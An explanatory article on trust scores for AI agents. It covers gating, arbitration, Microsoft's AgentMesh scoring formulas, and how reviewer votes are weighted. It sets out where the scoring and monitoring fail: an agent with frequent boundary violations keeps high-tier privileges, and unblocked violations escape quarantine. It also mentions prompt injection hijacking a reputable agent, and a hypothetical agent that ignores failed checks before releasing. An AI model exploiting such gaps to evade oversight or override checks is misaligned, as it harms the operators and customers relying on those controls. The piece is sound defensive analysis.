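# Trust scores for AI agents: how they gate actions and settle conflicts, and whether they can be verified

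## What a trust score is and where it acts

A trust score is a number computed from recorded evidence of an AI agent's conduct, and other parts of a system use it to make decisions. The evidence includes tasks that went well or badly, rules the agent broke, and ratings from others that dealt with it.

An AI agent, here, is a program built around a large language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) that pursues a goal by taking actions. It can open files, run code, call other software, send messages and, if given the means, spend money. A multi-agent system contains several agents that share a job or trade with one another. *Trustworthy Agent Network* (Yao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents moving from isolated use into networks where different kinds of agents coordinate by themselves.

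When agents divide work, each depends on results from other agents that it usually cannot inspect. Those agents may run on another company's servers. Even someone with full access to a language model cannot tell from its billions of parameters whether its next answer will be right. An agent could check a result by redoing the work, but that would defeat most of the purpose of dividing it. *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (Marsh, 1994), one of the first attempts to give software a usable notion of trust, remarks that if agents were transparent enough to reveal how far they trusted us, we would hardly need trust.

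### A release and three reviewers

In an invented example, a company sells an online invoicing service, and a team of agents maintains the software. A release agent assembles a new version and asks to release it to customers. Three reviewing agents read the change first. The security reviewer reports that the new version lets one customer open another customer's invoices, and votes to block it. The test reviewer approves because every test passed. The design reviewer finds the code tidy and also approves. No engineer is awake, so the controller, the component that holds the trust scores, applies the gates and settles conflicts, must decide whether to allow the release.

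The controller stores trust scores of 0.8 for the release agent, 0.9 for the security reviewer, 0.7 for the test reviewer and 0.6 for the design reviewer. It uses them at two points.

One place a trust score acts is the gate, a rule that permits or blocks an action according to the score. Suppose a company requires a score of 0.75 for an agent to release code without a human signature. An agent with a score of 0.8 could go ahead. If a couple of recent failures had lowered its score to 0.74, the same request with the same code would wait for an engineer, because the gate depends on the agent's record and not on the release itself.

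The other is arbitration, which means settling a conflict between agents' answers, claims or requests so that the system can act. Here the result depends on which rule the controller uses. If it takes a majority vote, the release wins two to one. If it adds up the scores on each side, the release still wins, 1.3 to 0.9. If it follows the reviewer with the highest score, it blocks the release. Blocking it keeps the invoices private if the security reviewer is right, but no score can establish whether the reviewer is right.

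Arbitration that picks the highest-scoring agent uses only the order of the scores, but a gate compares each score with a fixed threshold, so its value must be meaningful too. If every score in the system rose by 0.1, the security reviewer would still have the highest score, and a controller that follows the top score would behave exactly as before. The gate at 0.75, however, would let through agents that it used to stop.

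### Valid credentials, bad judgement

Several other things in such a system get confused with trust scores. One way to tell them apart is to consider an agent with valid credentials and poor judgement. Suppose the release agent signs its requests with the right cryptographic key and its account has permission to deploy, but it habitually dismisses failed checks as glitches.

An agent's key establishes who is acting. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025), which compares the trust assumptions in recent agent protocols, treats verifiable identity as a precondition for audit and redress but distinguishes it from trustworthiness. A score still needs an identity, because a record has to belong to someone. This is already awkward for AI agents, whose underlying models can be upgraded. *ERC-8259*, a draft agent registry posted on an Ethereum developers' forum, ties each identity to a fingerprint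 of the model and leaves open whether the identity may survive an upgrade. If it does, the score partly describes a model that is no longer running, and otherwise the agent loses its record with every upgrade.

The account's right to deploy is a permission, which defines what the agent may do. The Agent Payments Protocol, a standard from Google, PayPal and others for agents that buy things on a user's behalf, shows the limits of a permission. Each purchase carries a "mandate", a signed credential that records what the user authorised, such as a spending limit. Hu and Rong point out that a mandate certifies the authorisation but not the agent's reasoning. An agent with a valid mandate can still book the wrong flight. Permissions and scores are easy to confuse because a gate takes a score as input and outputs a permission.

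Reputation, in the narrow sense, is what others report about an agent. The reviewing agents might rate the release agent highly because it answers promptly and formats its requests well. A controller can use such ratings as evidence for a trust score, but it can also compute a score from its own logs alone.

A trust score concerns a history that somebody else keeps, whereas a model's stated confidence concerns a single answer and comes from the party whose judgement is in doubt. The release agent may attach "97% sure this is safe" to its request, for example. That statement may be very weak evidence, because language models produce false statements that are fluent and sound certain, as Hu and Rong note.

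So the release agent passes the checks on identity, permission and confidence, and probably the one on reputation. The system's only evidence about the agent's judgement is how its earlier releases turned out. If the company had to withdraw six of the last twenty, a score built on outcomes can reflect that. If the bad habit has not yet caused any harm, that score won't reflect it either. Hu and Rong call reputation a lagging indicator, and the description fits any score computed from past events.

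Designers sometimes put all of this in one record. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a survey of payment and trust infrastructure for agents, describes a proper agent identity as one that binds together the operator, the service address, the model version, the authority over a wallet, the permitted tasks and the evidence of past behaviour. This is a sensible way to store the information, but a gate must still use the right part of the record for each decision.

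### From Marsh to language-model agents

Early research on multi-agent systems mostly assumed that agents could be trusted. Marsh quotes a 1985 work by Rosenschein that calls it "absolutely essential" that the agents "are known to be trustworthy". Marsh thought this would work in a laboratory but fail outside it, where some agents would be malicious.

His alternative was to let each agent hold a number for every other agent it knew, from −1 for complete distrust up to, but never reaching, +1. He ruled out +1 because blind trust involves no consideration of the other party, and for him trust required some. He also tied trust to the situation. He would trust his brother to drive him to the airport, he wrote, and would certainly not trust him to fly the plane. Two formulas then did the work:

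situational trust = utility × importance × general trust

cooperation threshold = importance × perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + general trust)

An agent cooperates when its situational trust exceeds the threshold, which rises with risk and falls with competence. The threshold therefore acts as a gate.

The formula also goes wrong for negative values. Take an agent with general trust −1 and competence 0, in a matter with utility 0.4, importance 1 and risk 0.5. Its situational trust is −0.4 and the threshold is −0.5, so the agent passes despite being wholly distrusted and wholly incompetent. Doubling the risk lowers the threshold to −1, which makes it even easier to pass. Marsh noticed this problem, called the behaviour "clearly nonsensical" in his notes, and considered taking trust back out of the threshold. He had titled the chapter "An Example Heuristic Formalism". In present terms,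 his number is a heuristic score, meaning that its formula and weights come from judgement rather than from a stated model of what the number estimates.

Trust scores were first widely used among people, in online markets such as eBay, which published ratings of past trades to persuade strangers to send each other money. File-sharing networks had a similar problem with machines, since any computer on the network could offer a corrupted file. Later work often refers to two designs from those years. Jøsang and Ismail's Beta reputation system (2002) uses a record of good and bad outcomes to estimate the probability of a good one, and EigenTrust (2003), by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, merges the ratings that file-sharing peers give one another into one network-wide score. Hu and Rong, who recount this history, also cite a warning from Friedman and Resnick (2001) that even an ideal reputation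 system works only where honest feedback is plentiful and fake identities are hard to create. Neither condition seems assured for software agents, which anyone can copy.

Interest in trust scores revived with language-model agents. *ERC 8004*, a draft standard for Ethereum, appeared in August 2025. Ethereum is a public blockchain, a ledger kept jointly by many independent computers. The draft's abstract proposes that agents find and hire one another across organisations "without pre-existing trust", with more security for higher-stakes tasks, which range from ordering a pizza to medical diagnosis. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) sorts the new standards by the question each addresses. The Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, covers what an agent can do. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers which agent handles a task. The Ethereum draft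 covers which agents deserve trust, and has separate registries for identity, feedback scores and independent checks of an agent's work.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* cites a 2026 study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, which found that early adoption of the Ethereum registries was heavy on registration but "operationally shallow". The richer evidence was concentrated in a small subset of agents, so most registered agents have little track record.

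Language models also pose a problem that eBay sellers did not. They tend to follow instructions in any text they read, so an attacker can hide commands in a document or message, which is known as prompt injection. Hu and Rong observe that someone can manipulate an agent with a good reputation in the middle of a task and make it act against its record. The agent's past record is then still accurate but no longer helps predict what it will do next.

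### Other grounds for trust

A track record is only one reason to rely on an agent. Hu and Rong distinguish six, and the release agent can illustrate each.

| Ground | What it rests on | In the release case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent's description of itself | A profile that lists "production releases" as a skill | Whether the profile is true |
| Brief | A signed credential, usually from a third party | An auditor's certificate for the agent | The auditor's care, and anything since the audit |
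| Proof | Cryptographic or hardware evidence of what ran | A signed log showing that all tests ran on this exact code | Whether they were the right tests |
| Stake | Money at risk | A bond that the agent's vendor forfeits after a bad release | Damage larger than the bond, or damage nobody detects |
| Reputation | Ratings and history | The score of 0.8 | A first failure, or dishonest ratings |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | The new version reaches 1% of customers first | Harm within the limits |

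Hu and Rong use "reputation" broadly, for both ratings and accumulated history, so the term covers trust scores of every kind. They advise using proofs and stakes to gate actions that could do serious harm, and treating reputation as a layered signal, "never a single gate". It can rank candidates, set rate limits or decide whose work to spot-check more often. In their four-tier scheme, a minimum reputation and a refundable bond help lift the limits on a newcomer doing small, reversible tasks. At the high-stakes tier, reputation may be used to rank eligible agents but not to replace proof. Exposing customers' invoices would presumably count as high stakes, and by that standard the company's 0.75 rule is a design error if nothing else guards the release.

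The paper argues from the properties of each mechanism and reports no experiments, so its ranking of them is a considered opinion. That opinion is persuasive where a proof is available. To check the security reviewer's complaint, for example, the controller could have a test account try to open another account's invoice, and the result would count for more than all three reviewers' scores. But no comparable test exists for whether a design will be hard to maintain, or whether a customer's vague instruction was read correctly. Hu and Rong accept that proof needs a task that someone can specify and check, and that reputation can be used where formal verification is impractical. Much of what people want agents for falls into that second category, which is probably why scores persist despite their weaknesses.

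### What 0.8 could mean

If systems rely on a trust score, it matters what the score measures. Marsh noted that people interpret the same value differently, so a 0.5 from one person may be high praise from another. He offered a table of labels in which anything from 0.75 to 0.9 counts as "high trust", but admitted that people also disagree about what "high" means. He informally defined the value as the probability that the truster will behave *as if* it trusts the other agent. By that definition, the release agent's 0.8 describes the controller rather than the release agent.

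*A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) more usefully treats one agent's trust in another as a prediction that the other will deliver a good outcome. The score then estimates reliability, the probability that an agent acts correctly in a given kind of task. The kind of task matters because an agent can be reliable at one and unreliable at another, as in Marsh's example of his brother. *A Formal Framework for Modeling Trust and Reputation in Collective Adaptive Systems* (2016) therefore keeps a separate copy of the trust machinery for each service that agents provide. If the score is a probability, about four in five releases by agents scored 0.8 should go well, and the company can test this by counting how many do. A gate at 0.75 would then tolerate up to one bad release in four, which the company may not have intended.

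The score may instead only rank agents, so that 0.8 is better than 0.7 and means nothing more. A ranking would be enough for choosing which reviewer to follow, but it would not give the gate's threshold an error rate. Most scores now in use are weighted sums with hand-chosen weights, and their designers seldom state which of these meanings they intend. The controller deciding on a release may therefore not know what a score of 0.8 means, if it means anything.

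## How heuristic scores are computed and used to permit actions

In April, Microsoft (2026) announced the Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software for controlling what AI agents do. It is a useful example because its formulas, thresholds and much of its code are public. It works with popular frameworks for building agents, such as LangChain and CrewAI, so a company can add it without rewriting its existing agents. One component, AgentMesh, keeps a trust score from 0 to 1000 for every agent. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Rust crate*, the guide to the version for the Rust programming language, still labels the software a public preview.

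Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, a tutorial for the Python version, builds the score from five dimensions.

| Dimension | Weight | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | 0.25 | Whether the agent's actions pass the operator's rules |
| Security posture | 0.25 | Whether the agent stays within its boundaries, for example by not contacting outside servers |
| Output quality | 0.20 | Whether whoever receives the work accepts it |
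| Resource efficiency | 0.15 | Whether the agent keeps to its budget of text and computing time |
| Collaboration health | 0.15 | Whether its handshakes with other agents succeed |

Some of these names are broader than what the evidence measures. Output quality measures whether work is accepted, so bad work counts as good if nobody notices the problem. A handshake is an exchange of cryptographic messages in which two agents confirm each other's identity, which has little to do with how well they work together. Using handshakes as evidence is also partly circular. Under Microsoft's draft specification *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (May 2026), a handshake fails if the other agent's trust score is too low. If the operator counts that failure as evidence, the agent's score falls further.

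### From an event to a score

The toolkit turns each event into a signal between 0 (bad) and 1 (good). For every dimension it keeps a value from 0 to 100, which it updates with an exponential moving average, a running average in which each new observation has a fixed weight and older ones fade. The weight of a new signal is 0.1, which gives two formulas:

new value = 0.9 × old value + 0.1 × (100 × signal)

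score = 10 × (0.25 × policy + 0.25 × security + 0.20 × quality + 0.15 × efficiency + 0.15 × collaboration)

Suppose the invoicing company from the earlier example puts a new release agent under this system. The agent starts at 500, which corresponds to 50 in every dimension. Its first release succeeds. The toolkit records two good signals for each success, one for policy compliance and one for output quality, so both values rise to 55 and the score becomes 522.5. The second release fails. The toolkit records only one bad signal for a failure, for output quality, so that value drops to 49.5 and the score falls to 511.5.

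The agent has failed half its releases, yet its score is higher than when it started. If it kept alternating between success and failure, its compliance value would climb towards 100, its quality value would stay near 50, and its score would approach 625.

Microsoft says this asymmetry is intentional because an agent that fails a task may still have followed the rules. That is true, but an agent may also have broken the rules while completing a task. For example, a release agent that dismisses a failed check and ships the new version still gets credit for compliance if the task counts as a success. The operator can record the violation separately, but only if something detects it.

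The moving average also determines how much history affects the score. The latest 22 signals in a dimension carry about 90% of the weight. For an agent that produces one signal a week, they cover about five months. For an agent that reads files all day, they may cover only a few seconds, because each permitted read can count as a good security event. After fifty permitted reads, a single boundary violation lowers the score by about 0.13 points on a scale of 1000.

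### From a score to a permission

AgentMesh sorts scores into five tiers. In the tutorial, a "verified partner" has a score of at least 900, a "trusted" agent at least 700, a "standard" agent at least 400 and a "probationary" agent at least 200. Agents below 200 are "untrusted". The May specification keeps the weights but raises the minimums for standard and probationary to 500 and 300. An agent with a score of 450 is therefore standard under the tutorial but probationary under the specification.

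Both documents set 300 as the default score below which an agent automatically loses its credentials. In the tutorial, this cut-off falls inside the probationary tier, so an agent whose score is falling loses its credentials while it is supposedly still under observation, a problem the newer tiers fix.

Operators then attach permissions to the tiers or directly to the number. A Microsoft guide to protecting the tools that agents call describes how an operator can set a separate threshold for each tool. The Japanese implementation guide *Agent Governance Toolkit の Agent Trust によるエージェント信頼性管理* describes how the .NET version divides agents into privilege rings. An agent with a score of 900 gets full access, and an agent below 500 needs approval.

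The tutorial's example of a gate is a rule called "block-untrusted-writes", with the description "Deny write operations for agents below 700 trust". The rule's condition tests only whether the score is below 700, not whether the requested action is a write. The operator has to make sure the system applies the rule only to writes, and the tutorial's complete sample program doesn't do this. It passes the score and the tier to the rules, but no information about the action.

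If an operator loaded this rule into that program, a new agent with 500 points could not even read a file. It also could not improve its score, because the program adds evidence only after an action it has allowed. Without the rule, a new agent can pass 700 and count as "trusted" through task success alone, which is the only evidence the program records. If the other three dimensions stay at 50, this takes 21 successful tasks in a row, and the score levels off at 725. The agent would be "trusted" even though the program had not observed any security events.

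Another rule in the same file allows verified partners "unconditionally" and has the highest priority. The program stops at the first rule that matches, so for an agent with 900 points it never checks the other rules, including one that warns about long chains of delegation.

The documents also differ on what a new agent may do. The May specification suggests permitting actions at scores of 500 and above, which covers every new agent. In an earlier draft, Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), agents by default deal only with peers that score at least 700, and a worked example shows an agent with the standard 500 being rejected. The two thresholds could suit different purposes, but neither document connects its threshold to the rate of bad actions or the harm one would cause, so an operator has no basis for choosing 700 over 650.

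The May specification requires all trust operations to "fail closed", meaning that an error should lead to refusal. But in its table of failures, a failed score lookup returns the default score of 500, which just meets the suggested threshold for permitting actions. The toolkit also skips any rule that refers to missing information. The tutorial calls this a safe default, which is true for rules that grant permission but not for rules that deny it.

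### Good marks elsewhere make up for breaches

A weighted sum allows compensation, meaning a high value in one dimension can make up for a low value in another. This is harmless for some pairs of qualities. For example, a company may well accept slightly worse output from an agent that uses half the computing budget. But few companies would want those savings to make up for leaking customer data, and the formula treats both trades the same way.

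An agent with the maximum value in every dimension has a score of 1000. If it sends data to a server outside its permitted boundary, its security value falls from 100 to 90. Security has a weight of 0.25, so the score falls by 25 points to 975. A second violation lowers the score by 22.5 points, and later ones lower it by less, because each removes a tenth of the remaining security value. The agent drops out of the top tier only after five violations in a row, when its score is about 898.

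Further violations cannot take the agent's score below 750. Even when every recent security event is a violation and the security value is close to zero, the agent is still "trusted" and clears the 700 threshold for writing. An agent that violates its boundaries in 40% of security events, but is otherwise perfect, has an average score of 900, the floor of the top tier. If the violations come at random, the score typically varies by about 28 points in either direction, so this agent would spend roughly half its time with the privileges of a verified partner.

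The size of a violation has little effect on the score. The lowest possible signal is 0, so a single event can lower the score by at most 25 points, whether the agent exposed one invoice or all of them.

An agent can fail on two dimensions at once and still keep its credentials. If it breaks the operator's rules and violates its boundaries at every opportunity, but does efficient, well-received work and gets along with its peers, it ends up with 500 points, the same score the toolkit gives a newcomer. Automatic revocation begins below 300, so the agent would lose its credentials only if its work were also poor.

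An operator can change the weights, which is the obvious remedy. The table below shows the effect of different security weights when every other dimension is at its maximum.

| Weight of security | Cost of the first violation | Score if every security event is a violation | Violation rate that averages 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20 | 800 | 50% |
| 0.25 (default) | 25 | 750 | 40% |
| 0.50 | 50 | 500 | 20% |
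| 0.75 | 75 | 250 | 13% |

Constant security violations push an agent below the threshold for writing only if security has a weight above 0.3, and they lead to revocation only if the weight is above 0.7. With a weight that large, the other four dimensions hardly affect the score, so there is little reason to include them. Reweighting therefore reduces the problem but can't remove it without giving up the combined score.

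A separate minimum for individual dimensions works better. An operator could refuse writes to any agent whose security value is below 90, whatever its total, or could base the decision on the agent's lowest dimension value. The toolkit's rules can check individual values if the operator's program supplies them; otherwise, the toolkit skips the rule, as described above.

### What else can stop the agent

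The toolkit has other defences besides the score. A separate monitor watches each agent's behaviour. By default, it quarantines an agent that makes more than 100 tool calls in a minute, fails 20 times in a row, or is refused 10 times when trying to use capabilities it doesn't have. The toolkit also limits how many requests an agent can send, and a list of forbidden capabilities overrides any permission the agent holds. In the example in Microsoft's Rust guide, every deployment needs two approvals, so the release agent would have to wait for them even with a score of 1000.

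How much these controls help against the agent with the 40% violation rate depends on how its violations are detected. If the toolkit blocks each attempt and records it as a refusal, the monitor quickly quarantines the agent, after about 25 security events. If the attempts succeed and appear only in a later log, the monitor counts nothing, because it doesn't track security events as such. The limit on failures won't stop the agent either, because each success resets the count.

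The toolkit can also compare an agent's actions in the past hour with those of the past 30 days and raise an alert if the mix has changed sharply. This could help detect when someone has taken over a previously well-behaved agent. However, an agent that has violated its boundaries at a steady rate from the beginning wouldn't trigger the alert, because its behavior hasn't changed.

Quarantine ends automatically after 15 minutes, and under Microsoft's coordination draft the agent's failure and refusal counts then reset to zero. The monitor and the scoring engine are deliberately separate, so quarantine does not lower the trust score unless the operator writes code to connect them. The tutorial shows how to do this by recording a quarantine as a policy violation, which again lowers the score by at most 25 points.

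So the hard limits do more than the score to prevent serious harm, and the score matters most where no other control applies. One such case is the rule that allows verified partners unconditionally, because it removes other rules for agents that have collected enough points. Later additions to the toolkit also emphasize explicit controls more. In June, Microsoft (2026) announced the Agent Control Specification, a standard for placing checks at the points where an agent can fail.

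### Four ways to score the same agent

Microsoft's tutorial and its May specification give no reason for the five weights and report no test of how different weights would change decisions. The specification labels many of its numbers, including the 0.1 in the moving average, as a "default implementation" that others may replace. The rest of the project contains at least three other ways of computing a trust score, which show how much difference such choices make.

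Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* bases the score on four components: policy compliance (weighted 0.35), task success (0.25), normal behaviour (0.25), and identity, such as valid credentials (0.15). Each component runs from 0 to 1000 and has fixed penalties. A policy violation takes 50 points off compliance, which lowers the total by 17.5 points. A failed task takes 100 points off task success, which lowers the total by 25. The failed task has the larger effect even though compliance has the largest weight, because the penalties matter as much as the weights. An operator therefore can't tell from the weights alone which events lower the score most.

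The guide recommends three sets of thresholds, depending on how much risk a company accepts. To deploy software, an agent needs 800 points in the conservative set, 700 in the moderate one and 500 in the permissive one. The conservative set, recommended for regulated industries, lets an agent write data if it scores at least 600. Since the other three components are worth up to 650 points, an agent can reach that threshold with a compliance score of zero.

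Calibration usually means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that nine in ten cases scored 0.9 turn out well. The guide contains no such comparison. It describes each tier, but the descriptions don't always fit the formula. For example, "Trusted" agents are supposed to have "no recent violations", but an agent with sixteen violations in its last thousand actions can still score above 700 if everything else is perfect. The guide's sample report also shows a total of 750 for components that add up to 772.5 under the guide's formula.

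Microsoft's *agentmesh 3.7.0*, a release of the Rust version, uses the same five dimensions as the tutorial but takes an unweighted average of whichever ones it has data for so far. A new agent that does nothing but complete sixteen handoffs to other agents therefore reaches 907 points and the top tier. With the tutorial's weights and the other dimensions at 50, the same handoffs would give it about 561 points.

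This average can also lower an agent's score for good behaviour. Suppose the agent with 907 points has its first security event and stays within its boundary. The security dimension then enters the average for the first time, at 55, which reduces the score to 729 and drops the agent out of the top tier.

Microsoft's *agentmesh 3.2.2*, an earlier Rust release, contains a simpler scheme without dimensions. An agent gains 10 points for a success and loses 50 for a failure. Ignoring the effect of time, its score tends to rise if it succeeds more than five times in six and to fall otherwise. Agents that succeed 90% and 99% of the time both end up near the top, so the score is little help in telling which is better.

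In this scheme, every score shrinks by 5% an hour. An idle agent that starts with 1000 points falls below 500, the score assigned to unknown agents, after about 14 hours, and has 292 left after a day. Even an agent that completes one task every hour without ever failing sinks to a little over 200 points, which is in the untrusted tier. To hold 500, it would need a success about every 24 minutes.

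| | Tutorial and May specification | Calibration guide | Rust reward engine (3.7.0) | Rust trust manager (3.2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 500 | 200 to 700, depending on origin | 500 | 500 |
| Combination | Five weights | Four weights | Average of dimensions seen so far | One running total |
| Effect of a new agent's first success | +22.5 | Depends on its record | +50 if someone accepts its output | +10 |
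| Effect of a new agent's first failure | −10 | −25 for an ordinary task | −50 if someone rejects its output | −50 |
| One idle day at 1000 points | −48 | No change | No change | −708 |

A low starting score protects the system from unknown agents but makes it hard for them to build a record. The calibration guide bases the starting score on what is known about the agent. An agent with a verified human sponsor starts at 600, and one found running without registration starts at 200. An agent created by another agent gets 70% of its creator's score, so a creator with 1000 points can produce an agent that starts at 700 and counts as "trusted" before it has done anything. The May specification requires a starting score of 500 for every agent, although it lets a creator cap the scores of the agents it creates.

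Penalizing failures more heavily than rewarding successes makes sense when one bad action does more harm than one good action does good, which is probably true of releasing software. But it also pushes capable agents out of difficult work, where even the best will fail often. The guide counts failures in production three times as heavily as other failures, which reflects the higher stakes but doesn't account for how difficult the task was.

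Lowering scores over time also makes sense because the company may have changed the agent or its surroundings since the last observation. But a single number can't distinguish uncertainty about an agent from evidence against it, so an idle agent can lose points without having done anything wrong. If an operator applied the May specification's decay of 2 points an hour and its revocation threshold to the same score, a new agent would lose its credentials after a little over four days without use. Under the calibration guide, decay starts only after a week and removes at most 46 points in the first month.

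When an agent commits a violation, the specification also deducts points from agents that have worked with it. A critical violation by the release agent takes 100 points off its own score and up to 15 off the score of each regular partner. The security reviewer probably works with the release agent more than anyone else in the company does, so it would lose points for misconduct that it may itself have reported.

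### Scores for single messages

Some other designs score an agent's messages, either instead of its past behavior or alongside it. *Agoran* (Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues, 2025) proposes a marketplace in which agents negotiate over mobile network capacity, and rates each message with a rule-based trust score. Its formula, T = 0.15S + 0.85C, lets a high C compensate for a low S much more than the reverse. If both components run from 0 to 1, a message with the lowest possible S can still score 0.85, while one with the lowest possible C can score at most 0.15. With any threshold between those values, only a low C can block a message by itself.

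SGTO-MAS, another multi-agent design, combines a smoothed score with penalties for risk. Penalties can avoid some of the problems with weighted sums if they are subtracted from the final total, because no weight then reduces them, but someone still has to choose their size.

He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Knows Whom to Trust*, evaluate incoming messages using the language model's attention, which is its computation of how strongly each word should draw on the words before it. They found that certain parts of the attention mechanism respond to particular faults in a message, and they used these patterns to score messages on six dimensions. The system can hold back a message that scores below a threshold, and it keeps a running assessment of the agent that sent it.

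Such a system may catch an agent that an attacker hijacks halfway through a task, which a score based only on history can't do. But the method needs access to the model's internal workings, which companies that rent a model from a commercial provider usually don't have.

### More trust, more disclosure

People who gate access by trust score assume that a higher score makes it safer to give an agent more access. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) examined what happens to the agents that do the trusting. They built scenarios in which agents had to share information to complete a task, covering three broad settings and 19 more specific ones. The researchers set the level of trust between agents directly and varied it. For each scenario, they defined the minimum information the task required and counted anything shared beyond it as over-exposure.

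Higher trust made the agents more successful at their tasks and also made them reveal more than they needed to. The researchers call this the Trust-Vulnerability Paradox. The pattern appeared across several language models and multi-agent frameworks, although its strength varied. Dividing sensitive information among agents so that none held all of it reduced the oversharing, as did adding a guardian agent to oversee what the others shared.

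Because the researchers assigned the trust levels, the study can't show whether agents with a good record deserve the extra information. It does show that the trust level changes how much an agent gives away, even when the task requires no more than before. If a company lets its agents see one another's scores, they may therefore give customer data to a partner with 900 points without any gate checking the release.

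## How scores settle disagreements between agents

Agents that share a system can conflict in three ways. They can give different answers to the same question, as when the invoicing company's security reviewer reports a leak and two other reviewers approve the release. They can request a resource that only one can have, as when two agents want to deploy to the same server at the same time. They can also have opposed interests, as when a purchasing agent negotiates a price with a supplier's sales agent. A controller could use trust scores to settle all three kinds of conflict, but a score summarises past conduct, which is good evidence about who is right and much weaker evidence about who should go first or whose interests should prevail.

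### Two agents, one server

Two deployment requests can conflict even when neither agent is wrong, so the controller needs a rule for deciding which goes first. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared five such rules in a simulated grid where agents move from cell to cell. Each request was valid by itself, but some could not be carried out together, for instance because two agents wanted the same cell.

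The sequential rule handles requests one by one in order of arrival. The other four rules first collect all requests from the same time step. Joint rejection refuses every agent that wants a contested cell, while the other three pick a winner by permanent ID number, random ticket or rotating list.

The researchers put six agents into eight situations and tried all 720 orders of arrival under each rule. With sequential handling, arrival order alone produced four different outcomes in a situation with contested cells and six when agents moved in a line. The rules that collect requests first always produced the same positions, as long as the tickets and the list didn't change.

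Joint rejection achieves this at a high price. In a longer test, six agents had to get through a doorway within 24 time steps:

| Rule | Outcome depends on order of arrival | Agents that reached their goal | Agents that failed to move eight times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint rejection | No | 31% | 69% |
| Sequential | Yes | 90% | 4% |
| Permanent ID | No | 92% | 8% |
| Random tickets | No | 90% | 7% |
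| Rotating list | No | 89% | 8% |

When four agents had to visit a shared service point and return home, none made the round trip in time under joint rejection, but all four did under every other rule. An older version of the researchers' software, which checked requests separately, overbooked a shared object in all 72 test cases where demand exceeded its capacity.

None of the five rules uses a trust score. A controller that always favoured the higher score would behave like the permanent-ID rule while the ranking stayed the same, and the lowest-ranked agent would lose every contest. That agent would then complete fewer tasks and collect less evidence to raise its score. A deadline or a random ticket seems a better basis for choosing, and the score can still determine which agents may deploy at all.

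The agents in these tests followed a script. Chen and colleagues also examined recordings of 30 runs with language models, and the usable parts contained 5,379 requests but no contested cells. It is therefore unclear how often the choice of rule matters in practice.

### One question, two answers

In the dispute over the release, one side is wrong, and the reviewers' past records are evidence about which side. If their scores measure how often each reviewer is right, probability theory determines how much weight each vote should have.

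Suppose the security reviewer has a reliability of 0.9 and votes to block, while the other two reviewers each have a reliability of 0.6 and vote to release. If the controller adds up the scores on each side, release wins, 1.2 to 0.9.

The calculation below makes three assumptions. Before the vote, the release is as likely to be unsafe as safe. Each reviewer has the stated probability of being right, whether the release is safe or unsafe. The reviewers' errors are independent, so one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

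- If the release is unsafe, the security reviewer is right and the others are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144.
- If the release is safe, the security reviewer is wrong and the others are right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

These votes are four times as likely if the release is unsafe. The probability that it is unsafe is therefore 0.8, and the controller should block it.

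In general, a vote to block from a reviewer with reliability p multiplies the odds that the release is unsafe by p/(1−p), and a vote to release divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, so each vote gets the weight

weight = ln(p/(1−p))

This quantity is called the log-odds. The controller adds the weights on each side and follows the side with the larger total. Here it blocks, because the total is 2.20 for blocking and 0.81 for releasing. Nitzan and Paroush (1982) proved that under these assumptions no other way of combining the votes is right more often.

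| Reliability | Log-odds weight | Opposing 0.6 reviewers needed to outvote it | Number needed if scores are the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 12 | 2 |

The log-odds rule gives no weight to an agent with a reliability of 0.5, since its vote is no better than a coin toss, and negative weight to an agent below 0.5. Adding up raw scores gives both agents positive weight. In the release case, it also always produces the same result as a simple majority vote, because any two of the weights 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 outweigh the third. That result is right 79% of the time. The log-odds rule always follows the security reviewer and is right 90% of the time, which cuts the errors by about half.

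The rule needs accurate reliabilities, and estimating them is a separate problem. If the security reviewer's true reliability were 0.7, the probability that the release is unsafe would be 51%, and the controller would be close to guessing. A score like the one in Microsoft's AgentMesh can't be used in the formula, because a score of 900 doesn't mean that an agent is right nine times in ten.

A single number can also hide which kind of mistake a reviewer tends to make. Suppose the security reviewer catches 90% of unsafe releases but also objects to 30% of safe ones. Its objection multiplies the odds of a flaw by only 3, while its approval divides them by 7. The controller should therefore give the reviewer's approvals more weight than its objections, but it can't if it stores only an overall reliability of 0.8.

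The assumption of even odds is easier to replace. If 95% of the company's releases are safe, the same three votes leave a 17% chance that this one is unsafe. The release is probably fine, but blocking it still makes sense if a leak would be more than about five times as bad as a needless delay.

Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more than two possible answers, because agents that err independently seldom choose the same wrong one. For example, if reviewers are choosing among five possible causes of a bug, and wrong answers are spread evenly, two reviewers with a reliability of 0.6 who agree exactly balance one with 0.9 who disagrees. With six possible causes, the two outweigh the more reliable reviewer.

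### Copies of one reviewer

*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) explains that voting works for language models because repeated correct answers outvote uncorrelated errors. Reviewers that run on the same model may make correlated errors. They learned from the same text, so they may all miss the same flaw.

Suppose three copies of a test reviewer, each with a reliability of 0.8, approve the release, and the security reviewer, with a reliability of 0.9, objects. If their errors were independent, the approvals would multiply the odds of a safe release by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and the objection would divide them by 9, giving an 88% chance that the release is safe. If the copies always give the same answer, their three votes contain no more information than one, so the odds are 4 to 9 and the chance of a safe release is 31%.

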